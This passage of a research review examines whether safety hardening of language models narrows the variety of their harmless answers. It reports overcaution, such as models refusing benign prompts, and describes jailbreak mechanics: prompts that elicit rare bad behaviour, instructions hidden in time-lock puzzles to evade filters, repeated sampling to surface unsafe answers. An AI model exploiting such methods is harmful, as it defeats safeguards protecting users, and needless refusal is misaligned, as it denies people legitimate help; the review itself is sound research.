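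However, refusal and erasure have different aims. A language model that declines a request may still have the knowledge to answer it, and can use that knowledge when a request is clearly harmless. Erasure tries to remove the ability itself, so a generator that has successfully had nudity erased could not draw a nude even for an anatomy textbook. When erasure damages a related concept, the generator draws a wrong or distorted picture, which a count of refusals would miss. A rise in an image generator's FID therefore cannot predict how much hardening would narrow the range of stories a language model writes.

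In language models, the closest counterpart to erasure is the "away" loss in adversarial training, which makes harmful text less likely. If it damages similar material as erasure does, the harmless writing most at risk would be fiction that resembles the harmful text, such as a convincing poisoning scene.

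## Must robustness cost variety in principle?

In principle, a model could stop giving harmful answers without making its harmless answers less varied. A perfect filter would achieve this, because removing only the unsafe answers leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Real filters and training methods make mistakes, and several papers argue that some loss is unavoidable. But their theorems concern harmful prompts, perfect robustness or artificial cases, and none proves that a hardened model's stories must become more alike.

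### A perfect filter

Suppose a model gives answer y to a prompt with probability a(y), and let b(y) be 1 if the answer is acceptable and 0 if it is unsafe. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, define the ideal filtered model as

g(y) = a(y) · b(y) / Z

where Z is the total probability of the acceptable answers. For any two acceptable answers, Z cancels and g(y₁)/g(y₂) = a(y₁)/a(y₂). A story that was three times as likely as another before filtering is still three times as likely afterwards.

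For every answer that the filtered model can give, g(y)/a(y) = 1/Z. Its KL divergence from the original is therefore

KL(g ‖ a) = Σ g(y) ln[g(y)/a(y)] = −ln Z

No other model that gives only acceptable answers is closer to the original, because any such model p satisfies KL(p ‖ a) = KL(p ‖ g) − ln Z, and KL(p ‖ g) is never negative.

If one answer in a thousand is unsafe, Z is 0.999 and the divergence is 0.001 nats. If half are unsafe, the divergence is 0.69 nats. Most ordinary prompts produce almost no unsafe answers, so a perfect filter would barely change the model's outputs on them.

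A filter that makes mistakes can move the model much further than a perfect one. Suppose someone asks for a poisoning scene in a detective novel, and 1% of the model's stories contain instructions that would work. A perfect filter would move the model by 0.01 nats. A filter that also removed another 59% of the stories because they sounded sinister would leave 40% of them and move the model by 0.92 nats, nearly all of it from misjudging harmless stories.

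The divergence measures how much the filter removed, not how much variety the model lost. Suppose the stories fall into ten equally common plots. If the filter removes six plots completely, the effective number of plots falls from 10 to 4. If it removes 60% of the stories in every plot, all ten plots remain equally common. The divergence is 0.92 nats in both cases. Averaging over many prompts can also hide a large divergence on a few of them. If the divergence were 0.92 nats on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the others, the average would be only 0.009 nats.

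### Why training falls short of the ideal

The simplest way to get the ideal filtered model is to draw answers from the original model until one passes the filter. If a fraction Z of answers pass, this takes 1/Z attempts on average, or 2.5 when Z is 40%. Under a strong jailbreak, perhaps one answer in a thousand is acceptable, so it would take a thousand attempts on average.

Training the model to behave like this by itself is harder, because it writes one token at a time and has to anticipate where a text is heading. Suppose half of a model's stories begin in a swamp and half in a city, and 80% of the swamp stories but none of the city stories go on to use a forbidden word. A perfectly filtered model would begin in the swamp only 17% of the time. A program that just blocked the word would still begin there half the time. In this example, even perfect filtering makes the settings less varied,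 although the relative odds of any two acceptable stories stay the same.

Kim and colleagues prove that no efficient model can match the ideal in every case. Their proof uses texts that pose a hard puzzle and then propose a solution, with a filter that accepts only correct solutions. To pose puzzles with the right probabilities, the filtered model would have to determine in advance which ones have a solution. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not to find. It doesn't show that exact safety filtering is impossible for an efficient model, or that a close approximation would fail.

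The way training approximates its target affects variety. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argue that reinforcement learning loses diversity because of how it measures the distance to its target, even when the target is varied. Suppose the target is four acceptable story openings, all equally likely, and training can reach only the two imperfect models in this table.

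| Imperfect model | KL(model ‖ target) | KL(target ‖ model) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives one acceptable opening every time | 1.39 | infinite |
| Gives each acceptable opening 20% of the time and an unacceptable one 20% of the time | infinite | 0.22 |

Reinforcement learning with a weak penalty behaves much like minimising the first measure, which allows lost openings but not unacceptable ones. Minimising the second does the opposite. Kruszewski and colleagues tested a family of measures between these two on mathematical proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language. Measures close to the first gave the highest chance that a single attempt would work, while measures close to the second gave the highest chance that at least one of 256 attempts would. A developer hardening a model could similarly have to choose between allowing a few unsafe answers and losing variety, but a model that fitted the target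 better would reduce both problems.

Some of the lost variety also comes from inefficient training. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the largest average reward a model can gain for a given KL divergence from its starting point. On a safety task, drawing several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward came close to this limit. Two common reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, fell well short of it, so they moved the model further than the gain in safety required. The study measured divergence rather than variety, and it used a reward model to score safety. Errors in those scores do more damage as the KL penalty weakens.

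*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) proves a more abstract theorem about a conflict between validity and breadth. A learner sees valid strings from an unknown language and must eventually produce only valid strings while still covering all of them. For some collections of possible languages, no generator in a broad class can do both. In these collections, a learner may never identify the right language from valid examples alone. A learner that also sees strings labelled invalid can always identify it eventually. Safety training supplies labelled harmful answers, so the theorem does not directly apply to it.

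### Rare behaviour can be brought back

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that if harmful behaviour is merely rare, a suitable prompt can make it common. They treat the model's output as a mixture of two distributions, a badly behaved one with a small weight w and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − w. Each sentence in the prompt that is more likely under the bad distribution than the good one increases w. If such sentences are typically eᵈ times as likely under the bad distribution, k of them multiply the odds w/(1 − w) by roughly eᵈᵏ.

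The theorem guarantees a prompt that makes the model behave almost as badly as the bad distribution, to within a margin ε on a scale from −1 to 1. The prompt needs at most about this many sentences:

[ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4] / d

With d = 5 and ε = 0.1, the attacker needs 3.5 sentences if the bad distribution has a weight of one in a million, and 6.3 if it has a weight of one in a trillion. Making the behaviour a million times rarer therefore adds fewer than three sentences to the attacker's prompt. Generating 1,000 answers and choosing the best-behaved one adds only ln(1000)/5, or about 1.4 sentences.

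Any distribution can be split into two parts, so describing the model as a mixture assumes little. The stronger assumptions are that the bad part behaves badly after every prompt, and that each new sentence helps distinguish it from the good part, however long the text already is. To test the theory, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in for the bad part. About three sentences of its text were enough to change the ordinary chat model's behaviour, roughly as predicted. Disagreeable remarks are much easier to produce than working instructions for a weapon, so this is limited evidence about dangerous requests.

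If the assumptions hold, a model is safe from such prompts only when the behaviour's probability is exactly zero. Kim and colleagues point out that fine-tuning cannot achieve this. A perfect output filter could, and limiting prompt length could also help, since rarer behaviours take longer prompts to elicit.

The theorem does not cover harmless answers. It supports the claim of a trade-off only if removing harmful behaviour also removes harmless behaviour, as concept erasure often did in image generators.

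### Harmful and harmless requests overlap

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, no fast filter can detect every harmful prompt. An attacker can hide an instruction in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve, and disguise the puzzle as innocent text. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter has too little to solve it.

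Such a filter cannot distinguish the attacks from innocent prompts. If it accepts 99% of innocent prompts, it must also accept about 99% of the attacks, so it can block more attacks only by blocking more innocent prompts. This strict trade-off depends on standard cryptographic assumptions and a specially constructed model, whose behaviour Ball and colleagues concede may be contrived. It also applies only to filters outside the model, so it does not rule out a model that judges requests well itself.

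The problem takes a more familiar form in ordinary language. "How do I kill a Python process?" differs from "How do I kill a person?" by a couple of words, while a jailbreak that turns the second question into a long story may change hundreds. A rule that refused everything within two word changes of the harmful question would block the programming question and miss the story, and broadening the rule enough to catch the story would still block the programming question.

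Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, prove this for classifiers in general. If a distance measure puts some inputs with different meanings closer together than some with the same meaning, no single radius of robustness is right, because a small radius leaves the classifier open to attack and a large one makes it ignore real differences. Building a distance measure that always matches meaning is as hard as the classification problem itself.

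The experiments used handwritten digits. One classifier was guaranteed, for 87% of test images, to label the image correctly and keep that label after any change up to a certain size. The researchers made changes within that limit that led human judges to see a different digit. On images the researchers altered by hand, the classifier agreed with people only 12% of the time, because it tended to keep the original label.

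Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They found that the classes in real image datasets are well separated, and proved that a classifier can then be both accurate and robust. They blame the usual loss of accuracy on training methods. The two papers are compatible, because the outcome depends on whether the changes an attacker may make are large enough to reach another class. For language, they are large enough if we measure them by the number of words changed. They may not be if we measure them by how much the user's request changes in meaning, but that requires the judgement that the model lacks.

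Better training can supply some of that judgement. *Safety for Whom?* describes the aim as shaping refusals near the boundary, using pairs of prompts that share a topic but differ in intent. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each refusal in safety data into a stock statement of refusal and an explanation of why the request is harmful. Training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals while keeping safety at a similar level. They found that training on the stock statements had led models to rely on superficial cues.

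Al Hasan and Biswas give an example of such a cue. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish. In their audit, Falcon3-7B refused 9.47% of benign prompts, about twelve times as many as Qwen-2.5-7B, although both models almost never gave harmful answers. Most of Falcon's extra refusals were therefore probably unnecessary, at least for unmodified requests like these.

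Even a model that judged text perfectly could not separate every harmful request from every legitimate one. A novelist and a poisoner could send the same question, and a model that saw nothing else would have to treat them alike. The developer must then choose between helping both and refusing both, though a partial answer may be enough for the novelist. This limits the range of requests the model can answer fully, but it does not make its answers to other requests more alike.

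### Directions from refusal to compliance

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) look for a trade-off inside the model in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*. They study small changes to the vectors that represent the tokens of a harmful prompt. A refusal-escape direction is a change that moves the model from refusing towards answering without altering its internal representation of the prompt as harmful. A jailbreak works by adding up many such changes.

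They prove that a model cannot always remove these directions and keep its harmless behaviour intact. The theorem has four conditions:

- For very small changes to a harmful prompt, only certain directions affect how the model reads its harmful meaning.
- The relevant computations are real-analytic on a connected region containing both harmful and harmless prompts. Real-analytic functions are so smooth that if two of them agree on any small patch of the region, they agree on all of it.
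- The model must remove every refusal-escape direction exactly for the harmful prompts, and keep exactly the intended behaviour for the harmless ones.
- These two tasks require different functions from the same layers of the model.

A simpler case shows why the tasks then conflict. If a real-analytic function equals x² between 0 and 1, it equals x² everywhere, so it cannot also equal 3x between 2 and 3. But polynomials are real-analytic, and a polynomial can come arbitrarily close to x² on the first interval and to 3x on the second. The theorem therefore rules out only a perfect solution, and a very good one may still exist.

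Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved the last condition for every real model, and that weakening these directions may be enough in practice. In tests on five models, they found that adding blank placeholder tokens to a harmful prompt exposed refusal-escape directions. However, their method defined the directions as zero for the original prompt, so the tests cannot show whether that prompt already had any. Neither the theorem nor the tests show whether the conflict would affect the variety of harmless answers or some other behaviour.

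### More varied sampling finds rare failures

Variety and safety are linked most directly through sampling, because repeating a harmful prompt eventually produces even a rare unsafe answer. If each sample has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, 1,000 samples have about a 63% chance of including at least one unsafe answer.

Flatter sampling makes it easier to get an unsafe answer by sampling repeatedly. Suppose the first token decides whether the model refuses, and the odds of refusal are 999 to 1 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, the odds fall to their square root, about 32 to 1, which raises the chance of an unsafe answer from 0.1% to 3.1%. An attacker would then need only 23 samples for an even chance of success, instead of 693. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) found that drawing more samples, and more varied ones,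 made jailbreaks succeed more often.

Less variety can also reduce safety. Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) found in *Less Diverse, Less Safe* that systems which choose among several candidate answers became more likely to give an unsafe one when an attack made the candidates more alike.

Both findings concern harmful prompts. A model could write highly varied stories and still refuse a harmful request every time. The trade-off affects stories only when the same setting controls both story writing and responses to harmful prompts, such as when a developer raises the temperature for every request to get more varied fiction.

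### What is proved, and for which answers

| Claim | Basis | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Removing only unsafe answers keeps the odds between the rest | Theorem | Any prompt, if the filter is perfect |
| No efficient model can match every ideal filter exactly | Theorem, if P ≠ NP | Some constructed cases |
| A prompt can bring back rare bad behaviour | Theorem, if the bad part of the mixture stays distinct | Harmful behaviour only |
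| A fast filter cannot block some attacks without blocking innocent prompts | Theorem, under cryptographic assumptions | Specially constructed models |
| Removing all refusal-escape directions conflicts with harmless behaviour | Theorem, if the two tasks need different functions | Exact solutions only |
| Robustness to rewording leads to refusals of harmless requests | Imperfect classification, except where the wording is identical | Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones |
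| More or flatter sampling exposes rare unsafe answers | Probability calculation | Harmful prompts only |

For fiction, the argument that harmful and harmless requests overlap matters most, because it is the only one that directly predicts the refusals seen in hardened models. It predicts that these models will answer a narrower range of requests, and how much narrower depends on how well they can tell a sinister story from a dangerous one.

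## Can a model be hardened without changing its ordinary answers?

A developer can leave most ordinary answers unchanged by putting the defence outside the model. In Anthropic's tests, classifiers that check prompts and answers stopped most jailbreaks while refusing well under 1% of real requests. Other designs change the model itself but are meant to limit side effects. Some reward the model for helping safely instead of refusing, and others confine safety changes to parts of the model that ordinary prompts barely use. Researchers have measured how these designs affect refusals, helpfulness and exam scores, but they do not seem to have measured whether repeated answers to one harmless prompt become more alike, or whether answers become less novel.

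### Rewarding safe help instead of refusals

Refusal training teaches a model which prompts to answer and which to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* gives an example of how this can fail. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting a firework material from a distance, but refused a request for the same information in slightly more suspicious words.

Safe completion judges the answer instead of the prompt. OpenAI first uses SFT to teach the model three kinds of response: a full answer to a harmless request, a general answer without operational detail when a full one would be risky, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning that follows, two reward models score each answer from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness (h) and one for safety (s). The reward is

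r = h · s

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a useful alternative. The scores in this table are invented, and the example is a novelist who asks for a poisoning scene.

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene with instructions that would work | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal that suggests a different plot | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Vivid scene with no usable method | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

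If the developer had marked this prompt as harmful, a reward for correct refusals would favour both refusals over the vivid scene.

OpenAI compared two matched models, one trained to refuse and one trained with safe completion, on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful than the other model's on harmless and dual-use prompts, and scored more than one point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale on malicious ones. A flat refusal scored 1 on that scale, so much of the gain on malicious prompts came from replacing refusals with safety advice and alternatives.

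Human reviewers largely agreed with these automated grades. On 2,000 prompts, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time.

GPT-5's unsafe answers also tended to be less dangerous than o3's. On biology prompts, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 was trained with safe completion and o3 with refusal training, but the models differ in many other ways. The evaluation prompts came from ordinary use, not from a search for jailbreaks that work on each model, so these results are weak evidence about how often attacks succeed.

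Safe completion should widen the range of requests a model answers. OpenAI also loosened its policy on wrongdoing, and its models may now give a broad overview of well-known car theft methods, which could help a crime writer.

The effect on within-prompt diversity is unknown because OpenAI generated four answers to every prompt but graded each one separately, without comparing them. On a clearly harmless prompt, every answer should have a safety score near 1, so the reward is roughly h, and training on h can narrow a model's outputs, as training on any reward can. On darker prompts, the safety score could narrow them further. If two murder scenes are equally helpful but the safety model scores the darker one slightly lower, training would favour the gentler one.

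### Classifiers around the model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a defence that requires no change to the model's weights. One classifier reads the user's prompt, and a second reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the second classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

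The researchers trained both classifiers from a written list of rules, which they call a constitution. The one for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, and permits explanations of school chemistry and household products. Language models generated examples of forbidden and permitted content. The researchers then translated and paraphrased these examples and added known jailbreak techniques.

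Anthropic invited outsiders to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten test questions. After an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, no submitted jailbreak had gotten answers to all ten with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model gave. But this version refused far too much, and would have turned away about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai.

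For the next version, the researchers expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller model for the classifiers. The classifiers cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks about chemical weapons from 86% to under 5%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

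Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, greatly reduced the computation this defence needs. Their exchange classifier reads the answer together with the prompt, because an answer that looks innocent alone may be harmful in context. Their final system first checks every exchange with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations and adds almost no computation. It sends only the most suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate classifier.

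The table compares four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| Design | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
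| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The newest design would add less than 1% to the cost of running the model, assuming the oldest still added about 24%. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break it, and none found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions.

The other improvements are less certain. The paper compares its 0.050% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but its own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. Compared with that version, refusals fell by about a third, and the final system refused slightly more than the two designs before it. The evidence on robustness is also weak. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and a system with that same rate would still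 show one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

### What the classifiers leave alone and what they block

The classifiers do not change the model's next-token probabilities. If a prompt and its possible answers never trigger them, users receive answers from the same distribution as before, with the same variety. This follows from the design, and neither paper measured diversity. The classifiers also cannot restore variety that the model lost in post-training.

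Classifiers might let developers do less refusal training. On a sample of the testers' prompts, training the model to be harmless reduced attack success only from about 16% to 14%, while adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. But the testers had often reworded their questions to sound innocent to get past the classifiers, so the comparison may understate how much harmlessness training helps against more direct requests.

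Blocking harmless requests still narrows the range of requests answered, and a low average rate can hide a heavy loss in one subject. Suppose 0.5% of requests concern chemistry, and a classifier blocks 0.05% of all requests, all of them harmless chemistry questions. One in ten chemistry requests would fail, and no others would. The real loss is probably smaller, because some blocked requests are attempts to misuse the model. But Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in false alarms on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did.

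Neither paper gives a separate rate for fiction. Since the classifiers cover chemical, biological and similar weapons, a thriller about a nerve gas attack is more likely to be blocked than an ordinary murder mystery. An output classifier could also reduce the variety of answers to a single prompt if it always blocked certain plots.

An output classifier checks the text repeatedly, so longer stories also give it more chances to make a mistake. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens, so one alarming word is less likely to end an answer.

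### Limiting changes to directions that ordinary prompts do not use

Another approach changes the model's internal computation but tries to leave its answers to ordinary prompts unchanged. Much of this computation consists of multiplying a vector of activations, h, by a matrix of weights, W. If a safety update adds a matrix Δ to the weights, the result changes from Wh to Wh + Δh. The result stays the same when Δh = 0. Null-space methods look for a Δ that meets this condition for a sample of ordinary prompts but not for harmful ones.

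Suppose each activation vector has three numbers, and the third is zero for ordinary prompts. An update that depends only on the third number would affect a harmful prompt at (2, 1, 1) but not an ordinary one at (2, 1, 0). It would affect a murder story at (2, 1, 0.2) a fifth as much as the harmful prompt. The more closely the activations for fiction resemble those of the protected prompts, the better the method protects fiction.

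To construct such an update, researchers find the main directions in which activations vary across ordinary prompts. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors along those directions, then multiplying an update by

P = I − UUᵀ

removes its effect on them. Real activations usually vary at least slightly in every direction, so researchers treat the smallest variations as zero. The protection is therefore approximate.

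*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses this method while the model is running. It starts with a refusal direction, which is the average difference in activations between prompts the model refuses and prompts it answers. Adding this direction to the activations makes the model refuse. AlphaSteer learns a matrix that produces roughly the refusal direction for harmful prompts and roughly zero for ordinary ones. The researchers tested it against seven existing jailbreak methods on 100 harmful questions.

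| Model | Attacks blocked, average | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 91.9% | 92.4% → 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% → 97.3% | 97.2% → 95.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7% → 98.2% | 82.0% → 79.2% |

Adding the refusal direction to every prompt blocked all the attacks on Llama, but the model then answered only 4% of the safe prompts. The null-space constraint therefore prevented nearly all of the over-refusal while keeping most of the protection. These figures are averages across attacks, so they cannot be compared with the worst-case rates in studies of adversarial training.

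*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), a later paper that proposes a competing method, found that AlphaSteer had a worse trade-off than that method on three models, with an especially large loss of performance on Qwen2.5-7B. Sheng and colleagues measured refusals, mathematics and how often a judge preferred the model's answers, but not diversity or novelty.

### Protecting more prompts leaves less room for safety

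*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea during training. Its method, NSPO, uses reinforcement learning to reward safe answers, but removes the part of each weight update that would affect a protected sample of 1,000 prompts. This step replaces the usual KL penalty.

NSPO reduced Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers from 13.8% to 0.5% on HarmBench and from 41.9% to 19.5% on SORRY-Bench. Scores in general knowledge, mathematics and programming barely changed. Llama-3-8B also became safer, but its win rate against a weaker model on AlpacaEval fell from 96.2% to 93.2%. The safety tests used fixed prompts, so they do not measure how well NSPO resists attacks designed to defeat it. The main results include no measure of over-refusal or diversity.

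If the projection were exact, the model's next-token probabilities on any protected text would not change. That would preserve variety as well as accuracy, but only on text like the protected sample. The sample came from common-sense, mathematics and programming datasets, so a poem or a murder scene might use directions that it does not cover.

In practice, NSPO's protection was not exact even for general prompts. Niu and colleagues plotted Qwen's internal representations of these prompts before and after training. NSPO shifted them about as much as ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty did, and less than training without the penalty did.

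Adding fiction to the protected sample might help, but it could also weaken the defence. When the researchers increased the sample from 500 to 2,000 prompts, the model kept more of its general abilities but became less safe. They explain that a larger sample leaves fewer directions free for safety training. Choosing which prompts to protect, and how many, therefore still involves a trade-off between safety and ordinary performance.

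### A diversity score that measures repetition

*DNAlign* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that its null-space method improves safety without reducing "generation diversity". As the model writes, the method adjusts the model's internal state in the direction a small network predicts will lead to a better answer. A projection limits the effect of this adjustment on ordinary prompts.

Their diversity score measures repetition within a single answer:

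D = (1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)(1 − r₄)

Here rₙ is the share of n-token sequences that occur more than once in the answer. If an answer repeats 10% of its two-token sequences, 5% of its three-token sequences and 2% of its four-token sequences, its score is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.84. The score measures repetition only within a single answer, so a model that gave the same story every time would still get the maximum of 1 if that story never repeated a phrase.

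With DNAlign, the score on one dataset rose from 0.867 to 0.903 for Vicuna-7B and stayed at about 0.94 for Qwen-7B. DNAlign therefore did not make individual answers more repetitive, but these figures don't measure how much answers to the same prompt differ from one another. The safety evidence is also indirect, because Dang and colleagues did not measure attack success. A reward model trained on human preferences gave Vicuna's answers an average of 1.23 with DNAlign and 0.14 without it.

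### A removable safety patch

Developers often fine-tune a public chat model for a new task, which can weaken its safety training. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, propose a small patch that restores some of this training without retraining the model. They compare activations for harmful and harmless prompts in the original chat model, and take the average difference as a safety direction v, scaled to length 1. The patch changes each selected weight matrix W by

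ΔW = λ v(vᵀW)

This strengthens the part of the matrix's output that points along v and leaves the rest unchanged. With λ = 0.2, which the researchers used in their main tests on small models, the patch would increase a component of 5 along v to 6. The patch has no null-space constraint, so it also affects any ordinary prompt whose activations have a component along v.

The researchers tested the patch on eight versions of Llama-3.2-1B and four of Qwen3-1.7B. On average, the Llama versions scored 4.9 points lower on safety than the original chat model. The patch raised their safety scores by about 8.5 points, with little change in over-refusal or general ability.

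Fine-tuning had not lowered the Qwen models' average safety score, but it had already made them refuse many more harmless prompts, worsening their over-refusal score by 20 points. The patch made them safer, but with a sharper trade-off against over-refusal and general ability than on Llama. On some models, using harmless prompts from another dataset to find v reversed the patch's effect on over-refusal or general ability.

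Han and Takahashi used fixed test prompts and do not claim that the patch resists attackers who adapt to it. They measured harmful help, cyber misuse, over-refusal and general ability, but not diversity or novelty. Researchers could easily test diversity by sampling stories from the same model with and without the patch. They would not need a control model to account for extra training, because the patch involves none.

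## Can variety be restored without weakening refusals?

Several methods restore much of the variety that post-training removes, at least on harmless prompts. Of the methods compared below, only Verbalized Sampling, which changes the prompt rather than the model, has a reported safety test, and its developers report no loss of safety. The researchers who changed the training measured variety and quality but did not report whether their models still refused harmful requests or had become easier to jailbreak.

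### Rewarding rare answers

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes two early attempts to build variety into preference training. Diverse preference optimisation, or DivPO (Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025), changes the examples by marking a rare, good answer as preferred and a common, poor one as rejected.

Slocum and colleagues (2025) changed the penalty instead. The usual KL penalty combines two terms:

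−β KL(π‖π₀) = β H(π) + β Σ π(y) ln π₀(y)

The first term rewards entropy, H, and the second rewards answers that had high probability under the earlier model. Slocum and colleagues weight them separately. If the earlier model gave four equally good story openings probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and entropy has twice the weight of the second term, the ideal probabilities become 33%, 28%, 23% and 16%.

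Sinha and colleagues change the reward. Their method, inverse probability scaling, cancels the extra push that common answers get in ordinary reinforcement learning. It has four steps:

1. The model gives a group of answers to one prompt.
2. The program counts how often each distinct answer occurs in the group.
3. It divides each answer's reward by that answer's share of the group, with a lower limit on the share so that very rare answers do not get enormous rewards.
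4. Training continues as usual with the new rewards.

Suppose a group of ten contains five copies of correct answer A, three of correct answer B and two wrong answers. Without scaling, A gets 5 points in total and B gets 3. With scaling, each copy of A gets 1/0.5 = 2 points and each copy of B gets 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3, so both get 10 in total. In a simplified model of training, the probabilities stop changing when each answer's probability equals its share of the total reward, R(y)/ΣR.

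The researchers tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions. The share of solutions the model found rose from 16% to 44% on puzzles about cause and effect, from 32% to 90% on 3D reconstruction and from 9.5% to 61% on logic puzzles. The method also produced more variety among good answers in a separate test on designing drug molecules, where the number of distinct high-scoring molecules rose from 5,695 to 7,371, and from 418 to 1,580 under a stricter threshold.

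Sinha and colleagues did not test creative writing, where the counting step would be difficult. Unlike logic formulas, which can be identical, stories almost never match word for word, so a program would first need a rule for which stories count as the same.

### Six roles in one model

*Forty Shades of Blue* avoids this problem by measuring distance. Its method, MoDA, trains one model to answer in six numbered roles. The system prompt says only "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on, and the model works out for itself how the roles should differ. For each training prompt:

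1. The model answers once in each role.
2. A reward model scores the answers. The pass mark depends on five answers that the original model gave to the same prompt. It is their lowest score plus a fraction of the gap between their highest and average scores.
3. An answer that passes earns a bonus based on its embedding distance from the most similar of the other five. An answer that fails earns no bonus, however unusual it is.
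4. Penalties discourage excessive length, switching language and mentioning the role.

Developers can leave out the role when they want one ordinary answer. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off, before and after training. The quality scales differ between tests.

| Test | Distance between answers | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite-Chat (open-ended questions) | 0.132 → 0.482 | not scored |
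| NoveltyBench (creative and open-ended prompts) | 0.224 → 0.470 | 4.58 → 5.47 |
| HypoBench (scientific hypotheses) | 0.144 → 0.547 | 4.03 → 3.80 |
| PreScience (ideas for papers) | 0.155 → 0.176 | 4.25 → 3.96 |

DivPO reached 0.274 on Infinite-Chat. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the MoDA model named 40 different shades and the original model named 18. Even when the original model was given the same role prompts, MoDA's answers were 77% further apart than the original model's.

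Average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, mostly from large gains on two multiple-choice tests. But the model took those tests without a role, so the scores don't measure the quality of its varied answers. With reasoning switched on, the distance on Infinite-Chat rose from 0.136 to 0.909, while NoveltyBench quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. Some of that variety may be of little use to users. A version the researchers rewarded only for diversity gave the most varied answers, but its accuracy collapsed when it used the roles.

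*PRISM* (2026) also trains models to provide variety on demand. It reports that this keeps a model's attempts varied during later reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming.

### Keeping the range of subjects from pretraining

SFT teaches a model how to write a good answer, but it also teaches the model which subjects, places and characters to write about. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, separate the two:

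1. Before pretraining, another model adds short tags to each passage, such as its topic, location and main action. The new model learns to predict the tags as well as the text.
2. During SFT, every example answer also has tags. The model learns to write the answer that fits them, but the training ignores its predictions of the tags themselves. Its choice of subject should therefore stay roughly as varied as it was after pretraining.
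3. When someone uses the model, it first generates tags and then writes an answer to match.

One story in the paper began with the tags "LOCATION:Baghdad" and "ENTITY:Mir Hussein", and the model then wrote about a character of that name. The ordinary SFT model answered the same prompt with a story about a girl named Alice "who had a heart as vast as the ocean".

A judge model gave each story a one-word label for each of eight attributes, including genre, location and main character. The variety score is the average entropy of these labels.

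| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary SFT | With annotations | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

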